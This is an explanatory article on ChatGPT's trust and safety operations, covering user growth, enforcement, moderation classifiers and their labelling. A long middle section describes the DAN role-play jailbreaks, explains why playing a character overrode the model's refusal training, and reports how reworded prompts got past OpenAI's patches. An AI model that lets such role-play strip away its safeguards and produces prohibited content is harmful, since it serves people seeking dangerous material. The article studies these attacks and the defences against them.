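# Trust and safety operations at ChatGPT during its rapid growth

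## ChatGPT's growth and the work of enforcing its rules

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, which opened it to the public on November 30, 2022. A user types a message, called a prompt, and a large language model (a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word) writes a reply. OpenAI publishes usage policies, which set out what people may not use its products for, and employs a trust and safety team to enforce them. Social networks, online marketplaces and dating apps also have trust and safety teams, which write rules for how people may use a product, detect violations and act on them. OpenAI's team began very small, and the number of ChatGPT users soon exceeded every guess inside the company.

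### How many people use ChatGPT

OpenAI had planned capacity for 100,000 ChatGPT users. That was also the highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users, according to an account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on a blog. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users.

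The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, comes from the bank UBS, which estimated that about 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI gave its own figure of 100 million in November 2023, but it counted weekly users. A weekly count is harder to reach because someone who uses ChatGPT once a month is missing from most weeks, so the matching figures don't mean that growth had stopped for ten months. Growth was still uneven, and Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* has a July 2023 entry on the first fall in traffic since the launch, as measured by the analytics firm Similarweb.

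OpenAI's later weekly figures, most of them from the list that IT之家 compiled, run as follows.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | more than 800 million |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million |
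| August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion |

Several reports in 2026 that ChatGPT had a billion users relied on different measures. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. At the end of July, OpenAI announced a billion "active users" without specifying a period, in a statement that CTV News carried. OpenAI announced a billion weekly users on August 31 in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about advertising. The newest official figure is from a press briefing on December 2, where the company said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's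 chief executive, recalled the 100 million weekly users of 2023 and the traffic that came with them, saying "That felt like a lot at the time" in a speech quoted in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

None of these figures is an exact count of people. As of 2025, OpenAI counted logged-in users by their login and everyone else by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts, or someone without an account who uses both a phone and a laptop, can therefore be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that nobody outside the company knows when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its published totals, or whether it still uses this method.

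For the people enforcing the rules, the number of messages matters more than the number of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own logs, reports 451 million messages a day on consumer plans in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. At ten seconds per message, reading one day of the 2025 traffic would take more than 900,000 people working eight hours each, so software has to choose which messages a human sees. At the 2025 volume, a kind of abuse that appeared in only one message per million would still have meant about 2,600 messages every day.

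### One prohibited request, from rule to appeal

Enforcement starts when someone writes a rule. Researchers then train the model to refuse requests that break it, and software checks for violations that happen anyway. People review what the software finds, the company acts on the account, and the user can appeal. As a hypothetical example, a user might ask ChatGPT for a letter threatening a neighbour with violence.

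A rule against threats is hard to write because people can have different uses for the same letter. One user may want to send it, a novelist may want it for a villain, and a frightened person who has received it may paste it in and ask what to do. The rule's author has to decide which of these is a violation and word the rule so that two reviewers would apply it the same way. Some requirements come from outside the company, and OpenAI publishes separate explanations of how it complies with British, Australian and Brazilian online safety laws.

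Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. In the second, called post-training, it learns which responses count as good, and developers also add safety limits. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model will probably refuse a blunt request for a letter to scare the man next door. It may not refuse if the user describes a scene from a thriller, since it has little to go on except the words in front of it. A prompt written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. A refusal also applies only to one reply and doesn't restrict the account, so the user can rephrase the request and try again a minute later.

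Detection is meant to catch what gets past the model. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a public description of its procedures last updated in May 2026, lists several tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal or prohibited. Blocklists hold banned terms or addresses. Neither would be likely to catch our letter, which is newly written and can be menacing without using a banned word. That leaves the moderation classifier, a separate model from the one that answers the user, which scores text or images for categories of prohibited content. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving a result.

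The classifier will miss some violations and wrongly flag some permitted content. The second kind of mistake, such as flagging the novelist, is called a false positive. Two measures of the classifier's overall performance are recall, the share of violations it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real violations. Suppose users get ChatGPT to write 100 real threatening letters in a day, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 320 scenes from thrillers. Recall is 80%, but precision is only 20%, so four out of five flags fall on people who have done nothing wrong. A team can usually raise one of these numbers by letting the other fall.

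Trained reviewers read flagged content to distinguish novelists from other users, and they decide whether the user broke a rule and what to do about it. In the case of the letter, the evidence might be ten messages earlier, where the user mentioned a real street and asked what time people usually get home from work. Finding it takes minutes per case, and reviewers have little time. OpenAI says its team "may review" flagged content, which does not promise that a person looks at every flag.

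After OpenAI finds a violation, it takes an enforcement action, such as a warning, a blocked reply, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI says the factors it weighs include the severity of the violation, earlier violations and legal requirements. A new user who asks for one abusive letter might get a warning, while a user who repeatedly asks for more and gives the target's name and address would more likely lose the account. In the most serious cases, OpenAI may also make a law enforcement referral, which means it decides on its own to report a user to the police. This differs from handing over data because a court or the police demanded it.

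Banning an account does not always keep a person off ChatGPT. One person can hold several accounts, which makes it easier to return after a ban and also makes users harder to count. Since April 2024, people have been able to use ChatGPT without an account, so some users have no account to suspend.

Finally, the novelist who has lost an account can appeal by writing to the trust and safety address or to customer support. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses its decision. But the company again avoids firm commitments, saying only that it "may notify" the user of its reasons and may reassess the case, and it sets no deadline. Besides being a matter of fairness to the user, appeals are among the few ways a team learns about its false positives, though it hears only from people who knew something had happened to them and cared enough to write.

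### How a chatbot differs from a social network

Much of this work would be familiar to anyone who has moderated Facebook. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who do such work, interviewed Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, and Todor Markov, a safety researcher there. According to *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, the institute's director, Sahar Massachi, came away convinced that they were doing the same job as its members. They dealt in trade-offs, expected users to work around their controls, and found it more useful to think about bad actors than about bad text. Some of the work was unglamorous, such as making sure that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, did not draw penises on the day it launched.

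Massachi went further and counted alignment research as the same kind of work, which stretches the term a good deal. Alignment researchers try to make AI models, including models more capable than today's, behave as their developers and users intend. They can work for years without deciding what should happen to a user's account.

The comparison with social networks holds up well for writing rules and hearing appeals, but it is weakest for detection. Other people can see a threatening post on a social network, so the target or a bystander can report it. When someone asks ChatGPT for a threatening letter, only that person sees the response. The target finds out when the letter arrives, and even then has no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

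OpenAI accepts reports from users and outsiders. Besides warnings and account restrictions, the measures it lists include stopping people from sharing a piece of content, hiding a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has published) from its store, and deleting a post in its forums. There is also an Explore feed, which ranks users' posts partly by how recent they are and how many likes they have. These parts of the product resemble a social network because strangers see each other's material there. In an ordinary conversation, nobody else is present to report a violation, so detection depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own software.

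Other users cannot see those conversations, but the company monitors activity through automated systems and human review. Better detection therefore means more inspection of things people typed believing themselves alone, a problem that is much smaller for a network of public posts. OpenAI can avoid this problem for some purposes. Chatterji and colleagues used software to remove personal details and sort the messages by topic, and no member of the research team read any of them. Enforcement cannot work entirely this way, at least while a human is supposed to judge questions such as whether a particular user was writing a novel.

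Outsiders can learn little about misuse from the same study's general statistics, because its samples of classified messages leave out banned accounts, deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18. These exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary use, but they remove many of the people a trust and safety team worries about most.

A social network mostly distributes what its users write, whereas OpenAI's own model writes roughly half of every ChatGPT conversation, counted by turns. This lets OpenAI prevent some harmful text from being written at all, which a social network can't do, because the model can refuse to produce it. But the fault may also be OpenAI's. If the model gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question, there is no user to punish, and someone has to fix the model. A detection system therefore has to check both the user's messages and the model's, and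 a reviewer has to work out which caused the problem.

By late 2026, even "half the text" was out of date for some users. In September, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on personal agents that act without a prompt. According to Mediasat, they browse the web on their own computer, sign in to a user's accounts with permission, and pay for things once the user confirms. Such an agent could break the rules through its actions on a website, without any prohibited request for a classifier to score.

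### What existed at launch

OpenAI had far fewer tools for enforcing its rules when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It had trained the model to refuse some requests, and it used its Moderation API, a free service that gives developers access to its moderation classifiers, to warn users or block text that was sexual, hateful or violent or that promoted self-harm. That same month it had stopped approving developers' applications one by one. In the launch post, OpenAI conceded that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions and that the classifiers would miss some violations and flag some innocent text, and it asked users for feedback.

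## The DAN jailbreaks and OpenAI's repeated fixes

Much of the early feedback on ChatGPT showed people getting it to break its own rules. Their best-known method was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of jailbreaks in which users asked the chatbot to play a different AI with no restrictions. Through most of 2023, users kept writing new DAN prompts as OpenAI blocked old ones.

### From the first DAN to DAN 6.0

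A 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only the name Walker wrote the first version of DAN. After reading a Reddit forum where people made ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl", he spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt, as Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). He posted it in December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) lists some of DAN's statements: the CIA killed President Kennedy, Hitler was "a product of his time", and AI would become too smart for humans to control at 11:11 on a December morning in 2045.

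Most of this was more embarrassing than dangerous. Walker said he wanted a neutral character, unlike the "evil" ones other users were making, and he thought OpenAI's restrictions also blocked things they shouldn't have.

Within days the prompt stopped working for some users. ChatGPT would still play DAN but refused certain questions, including ones about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had intervened. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as "DAN 2.0", "DAN 3.0" and so on. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, agreed that OpenAI should take responsibility for its model but thought it had become too restrictive.

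Reddit user SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on February 4, 2023. It put more pressure on the chatbot to stay in character, and it went viral. Few people outside the forum had noticed Walker's post in December. By February, ChatGPT had roughly 100 million monthly users by UBS's estimate, and a national newspaper was writing about a prompt from Reddit. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates two more versions, DAN 6.0 and "Simple DAN", to February 7, three days after DAN 5.0. Some of the output Vice collected was uglier than the December examples, including a call to replace democracy with a dictatorship and a story about a secret society making a virus to control the population.

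SessionGloomy told Getahun that making DAN was fun, and partly a contest with the other DAN makers over whose post would be most popular. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases" and also wanted to help programmers by exposing its failures.

After that, the version numbers became less reliable, since anybody could post a prompt and give it the next number. A blog post by the speech-recognition company Deepgram counts more than ten versions of DAN, but that figure is approximate. Other prompts used characters with different names, such as STAN, PACO and Based. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, started a website called Jailbreak Chat to collect them. Visitors could add prompts and vote on how well they worked, and Albert's newsletter on the subject soon had several thousand followers, according to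 Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. By then some of the results were more serious. One visitor sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4, the stricter model that OpenAI had released in March, to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail.

### Why a role could undo a refusal

Role-play prompts could get past ChatGPT's training partly because of how the model had learned to refuse requests. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with four of the people behind ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, described a large group of people who read prompts and responses and judged which of two responses was better. OpenAI then trained the model on those judgments. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that the model "automatically learned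 refusal behavior" this way. Refusal was therefore a tendency the model had picked up from examples, not a rule enforced by a separate part of the program.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a common hypothesis that a model's learned tendency to refuse can fail in two ways. First, training rewards the model for being both helpful and harmless, and some prompts bring those goals into conflict. Second, the model learned to write about almost everything from an enormous body of text but learned to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may not refuse a request that looks unlike those examples.

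Role-play can cause both problems at once. Playing a character well is an ordinary way to be helpful, and people often ask ChatGPT to do it, so refusing means doing the task badly. A long scenario about an invented AI also looks very different from a blunt request for something prohibited. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave the Post a simpler explanation. The model, he said, only predicts which word is most likely to come next. If the text so far sets up a character who ignores rules, the most likely continuation is what that character would say.

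This is still a hypothesis, and the 2025 taxonomy describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. But the hypothesis fits the history of DAN reasonably well, including that ChatGPT sometimes accepted the role and still declined the question. The instruction to play the character competed with the model's refusal training, and small changes of wording could change the result.

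### How the prompts spread

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts, relying mostly on users' own tags. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The total includes only jailbreaks that people shared in those places, so it is not an estimate of how many existed.

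Shen and colleagues sort the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts whose writers may never have spoken to each other. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and typically reached seven of the 14 sources.

The original DAN and its close variants were the earliest of the large clusters and the most widespread. Shen and colleagues first saw the cluster on January 8, 2023, and it stopped spreading after October, which they think may be because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT. DAN is older than that, since Walker had posted it in December. The study's jailbreaks from the main ChatGPT forum start only in February, so the January sighting came from a smaller forum. More elaborate prompts that still used the DAN character kept appearing until late November.

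Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they came out. That account probably mattered more to OpenAI than several hundred of the one-time posters.

Jailbreaks usually surfaced on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. In principle this gave OpenAI a three-week head start, at least on Reddit, where the forums were public. On Discord, some users asked each other not to repost prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The head start also shrank during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the newest large clusters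 appeared only on the website FlowGPT.

When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks landed close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. A filter strict enough to catch every DAN would therefore also catch many people writing fiction or playing text adventures. The novelist's threatening letter posed the same problem, but here the innocent users are also asking for role-play, which is what makes the jailbreak work.

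The study also found that the oldest of the five most effective jailbreak prompts had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked for all of that time, because a prompt can stay online after OpenAI's changes stop it from working.

### Filters, new models and adversarial training

OpenAI said little publicly about DAN. It declined to comment to the Post and Vice, so much of what outsiders know about its fixes comes from watching ChatGPT's behaviour. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had told the Post in December 2022 that the company was updating the model every week. Agarwal told Heaven that in the weeks after launch, staff assessed the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Many of these were jailbreaks. Some came from viral posts on Twitter, and others from people who contacted the company quietly.

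OpenAI's quickest fixes appeared to be filters. Around the time DAN 6.0 came out, Vice noticed what seemed to be additional ones. Its reporters could still get ChatGPT to play DAN, but it refused when they asked for the worst word it knew and for a government secret. Fixes like this can stop a known prompt, or its crudest results, within days, but they are much less effective against a newly rewritten prompt.

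New model versions took longer to arrive, but researchers could measure their effect. Shen and colleagues combined five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policies restricted. They asked each question five times and counted an attack as successful if the model answered. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested a single popular jailbreak on 100 sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 in the table below is the model family ChatGPT launched with.

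| Model version | Success rate in Shen and colleagues' tests | Answer rate in Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 68.5% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 67.1% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 10.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 68.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | not tested | 31% |

Both studies found that GPT-3.5 barely improved between March and June, months after DAN had become famous. Their results for GPT-4 differ somewhat. OpenAI said at its release that it had stronger restrictions than earlier models, and it resisted the one jailbreak that Chen and colleagues used better than GPT-3.5 did. But on Shen and colleagues' larger set of prompts, the March versions of the two models did equally well on average. GPT-4 did improve by June, but it still answered 31% of the questions, down from 78%.

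The averages in Shen and colleagues' tests are hard to interpret on their own because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. The 13 subjects included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which OpenAI's policies restricted but the model mostly discussed anyway. For illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of plain questions and 52% of those with a jailbreak prompt added, and the most effective prompt got an answer every time.

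In November, GPT-3.5 answered about 10% of the questions when a well-known jailbreak was attached and about 42% when the researchers asked the same questions plainly, so the jailbreak now made the model less likely to answer. The researchers then attached the old jailbreak prompts to harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, and the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak itself, regardless of the question that followed. It's hard to think of another explanation for these refusals.

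This safeguard blocked familiar jailbreak prompts much better than variations on them. When Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of rewording, and the best prompt's rate rose from 48% to as high as 86%. The average was still well below March's 68.5%, so the fix helped. But three prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording, and someone trying to misuse the model needs only one.

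Both studies tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, so they didn't test every check in the ChatGPT product. Shen and colleagues also added OpenAI's moderation classifier to the March version of GPT-3.5. It cut the average success rate by only 9 percentage points, but cut the most effective prompt's success rate by 43 points.

OpenAI's most ambitious fix was adversarial training, which changes the model itself. As Heaven describes it, one chatbot attacks another by writing text intended to push it past its usual limits. Successful attacks go into ChatGPT's training data in the hope that a later version will learn to ignore them. Agarwal said that OpenAI also added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data. This lets researchers train the model to resist those jailbreaks and then check whether the next version does.

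Training a model against an attacking chatbot has two advantages over a filter. The chatbot can produce attempts in bulk, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait for Reddit users to invent them. And because training alters the model's general tendencies, it can also help against new prompts that resemble the ones in the training data. Very different prompts may still get through, and the benefit only arrives with the next version of the model. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that any safety measures added after the fact are inherently limited because the model has already learned from toxic and biased text. The alternative is to choose the original training data more carefully, which Jernite said was much more laborious and expensive.

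Leike was optimistic that adversarial training would make jailbreaking "a lot more difficult" but said it wasn't clear whether the problem would ever go away entirely. The measurements from later in 2023 are consistent with that, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. The refusals to add one and one suggest that a good part of the November drop came from something closer to a filter.

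OpenAI could also act against the people writing the prompts. A spokesperson told Metz in April 2023 that the company encouraged users to push the limits of its models, but would warn or suspend those who kept sending prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them. OpenAI later added a rule against circumventing its safeguards to the usage policies, though it had no automatic ban for repeat abusers. It was difficult to encourage testing while punishing abuse, because testers and abusers may send exactly the same messages.

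### Free testing or an arms race

The jailbreaking arguably helped OpenAI. Sean McGregor, the founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that the company was treating the chatbot as "a data operation" and that users were helping to build its guardrails with their queries. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point when he reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts: "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's staff and outside groups had done this before the launch, but the company still learned a great deal from the public afterwards.

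Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers. On April 11, 2023, OpenAI started a bug bounty programme that offered outsiders $200 to $20,000 for reporting security flaws, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). The programme did not pay for jailbreaks. Its rules at launch put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope", according to SC Media, and a later version of OpenAI's terms excludes "DAN and related prompts" by name. Anyone who found a jailbreak could report it through a separate form, without payment.

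OpenAI left jailbreaks out of its first bounty because, it said, safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that can be fixed one at a time, and often need substantial research. The DAN series supports this, since each time OpenAI fixed one prompt, users wrote another that did the same thing in different words. A bounty on jailbreaks could have meant paying for endless near-duplicates. But OpenAI's reason also weakens the more optimistic version of the argument that jailbreakers test the model for free. If one jailbreak report can't lead directly to a repair, thousands of them are less useful than they seem, at least until researchers find a way to learn something general from them. OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty in March 2026, this time for safety problems, and again excluded jailbreaks, though it runs occasional private programmes on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

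Another drawback of free testing was that OpenAI got working jailbreaks no earlier than the people who wanted to use them. The security bounty's terms require participants to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI allows them to publish it, whereas a DAN author posted the working prompt on Reddit straight away. On Discord, some people deliberately kept their prompts private, so other members got them but OpenAI may not have. Public testing was therefore most thorough for jailbreaks by users who wanted an audience.

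Vice described the exchange as "something like an arms race", and Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that it would be "sort of a race", with some jailbreaks failing as models changed and people finding new ones. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that newer versions of DAN succeeded more often than older ones, which OpenAI had begun to block. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI was arguably losing, at least with GPT-3.5, but by November the published DAN prompts had mostly stopped working.

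The two views are more compatible than they sound. OpenAI used data from public jailbreaks, but the data was most useful for defending against attacks that were already public. A more determined user could reword an old prompt or find an obscure one. The main change over 2023 was that this took more effort, which matters a good deal when most of the people trying are students with only a few hours to spend on it.

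In 2026, the effort needed to jailbreak a model is still the best measure of its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for another 2026 model, GPT-5.5, in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder.

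## The classifiers that screened conversations

A user whose jailbreak works on the model still has to get past OpenAI's moderation classifiers. OpenAI had developed them before ChatGPT existed, to check the inputs and outputs of the language models it offered to developers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published three months before ChatGPT's launch, explains how OpenAI built them. Todor Markov is the safety researcher whom the Integrity Institute interviewed.

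### Eight scores for each text

The 2022 classifier gives every text eight scores. Five cover sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence. Separate scores let a team treat an erotic story far more leniently than sexual content about a child. The first public version left out harassment because the researchers were still improving it.

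The definitions also list what doesn't count. Sex education is allowed, and so is quoting a hateful statement to comment on it. Fiction is harder to classify. The sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence, although Markov and colleagues concede that it may be acceptable in a story.

The classifier started as a small GPT model, the same general kind of network that writes ChatGPT's replies. The researchers replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one per category, so it produces scores but can't write text.

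### Where the labelled examples came from

A classifier like this learns from examples that people have labelled. Markov and colleagues took examples from public datasets and web pages, synthetic text, and the real traffic of OpenAI's customers. To see how much each source helped, they trained models on growing mixtures of these sources and tested them on real traffic. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how much precision a classifier keeps as a team lowers the threshold to catch more violations. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of violations in the test data.

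| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 examples from real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

Training on real traffic improved the classifier by far the most. Public datasets consist largely of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer ones. The classifier was close to useless at detecting self-harm until it was trained on real examples.

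The synthetic text was still useful for two purposes. Public examples of self-harm were scarce, so the researchers began by having GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write some from a template with randomly chosen details, such as who was speaking and how well they could spell. They also used synthetic text to correct a bias in an early version of the classifier, which had labeled the phrase "black women" hateful with high confidence. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier could learn that neither the insult nor the name of the group is hateful on its own.

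People then had to read and label the texts. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing company Sama from November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

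Accounts of the workload also differ. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Markov and colleagues describe better conditions, in which counsellors vetted labellers beforehand and labellers could opt out. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had believed Sama was offering individual counselling, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

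Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said it cancelled because OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories in a separate pilot project. OpenAI replied that it had never meant to collect images of child sexual abuse.

Markov and colleagues don't name their labelling companies, so Sama's labels may not have gone into this classifier. But the dates and subjects match, and OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT.

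The documents Perrigo saw also show how hard the labelling could be. One worker, reading an explicit story in which a victim's consent became ambiguous, asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The file contains no reply. Markov and colleagues warn that vague instructions make labellers fall back on their own judgement, and that inconsistent labels interfere with the model's training. They held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and had auditors check the labels. The auditors concentrated on suspected violations because so much of the text was clean that a labeller who marked everything as clean would have looked almost perfect in a random check.

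### Finding rare violations in real traffic

Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of the prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone reading prompts at random would have to read nearly 6,000, on average, to find one such threat. Labelling enough threats this way would be too expensive.

The researchers used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps to choose what people label next. They took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal details and used the classifier to score every text. Of the texts they sent for labelling, some were chosen at random, some had high scores and were therefore likely violations, and some had scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain and a label would improve it most. After labelling, they retrained the model and repeated the process.

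They tested the method over three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. Around 40% of the texts chosen by active learning contained a violation, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. At the rates they report, a batch of 2,000 random texts would include about two cases of self-harm, and a batch chosen by active learning about 37. Active learning can only find abuse that the model already partly detects, so a new kind that scored near zero would turn up only in the random selection.

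Markov and colleagues compared the finished classifier with Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. On OpenAI's public test set, its classifier scored 0.80 for hateful content and Perspective scored 0.69. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored higher in four of the five categories. Each tool did best on text labelled according to its own definitions, so neither result is strong evidence of which was better in general. OpenAI's classifier also beat Perspective at detecting hate in two datasets that neither company had labelled.

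### From a score to an action

The classifier gives a text a score from 0 to 1 in each category and flags it when a score passes that category's threshold. In an example from *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, it flagged a single frame of a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The output doesn't include the thresholds. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* complained that developers have to guess them, and another developer asked whether a sexual score of 50% meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt.

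A company can set a different threshold for each category or situation. In a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said that Sora, its video generator, applied "much stricter thresholds" to sexual, violent and self-harm content when the subject appeared to be under 18. A company can also set several thresholds on the same score. In a hypothetical case, it might queue a message for human review at a score of 0.7 and block the reply at 0.95.

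A flag in ChatGPT typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI bans accounts only in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's EU Digital Services Act report, which covers most of 2024, adds that an automated system tracks each account's violations and warns users that they could lose access.

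Human reviewers become involved mainly when an account is at stake. OpenAI's EU report states that the violations that could end an account "are typically a result of manual review", and that a person also handles appeals. A user affected by a false positive should therefore usually lose a reply or get an unnecessary warning, and much less often lose the account.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a step between a warning and a ban for users who try to find or create sexual material about children. ChatGPT deletes the conversation, pauses the user's access for 24 hours and points them to specialist help, Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

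### What OpenAI screens in ChatGPT

OpenAI's descriptions of its screening are spread over several documents. Together they cover the following parts of ChatGPT.

| Part of ChatGPT | What OpenAI says it uses |
|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and uploads | Automated tools, including an internal version of the Moderation API |
| Conversations that users share by link | A specially trained version of the Moderation API |
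| GPTs | The same, plus classifiers that look for fake brands in the GPT Store |
| Uploaded images and video | Classifiers from the child-protection charity Thorn, and hash-matching against known abuse material |
| Audio | Classifiers that work in real time |

The entry on audio comes from a statement by OpenAI (2025) on child safety. The public Moderation API doesn't handle audio, according to OpenAI's current guide. ChatGPT's internal classifiers evidently differ from the public ones, so outsiders who test the free API learn only roughly how well OpenAI screens its own product.

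The amount of automation also varies. OpenAI checks each GPT when its creator first makes it shareable and again when the creator submits it to the store. The company can remove a GPT from the store without human review. When Thorn's classifiers flag an upload, OpenAI takes it down temporarily and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal.

### The 2024 version and later additions

In September 2024, OpenAI released a version of its Moderation API built on GPT-4o, which handles images as well as text. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two new categories, one for advice on breaking the law and one for such advice when it involves violence. There were now 13 categories, six of which also worked on images. Sexual content involving minors is not among the six, and an image sent without text automatically scores 0 in that category, so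 a developer who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the image had been checked and found safe.

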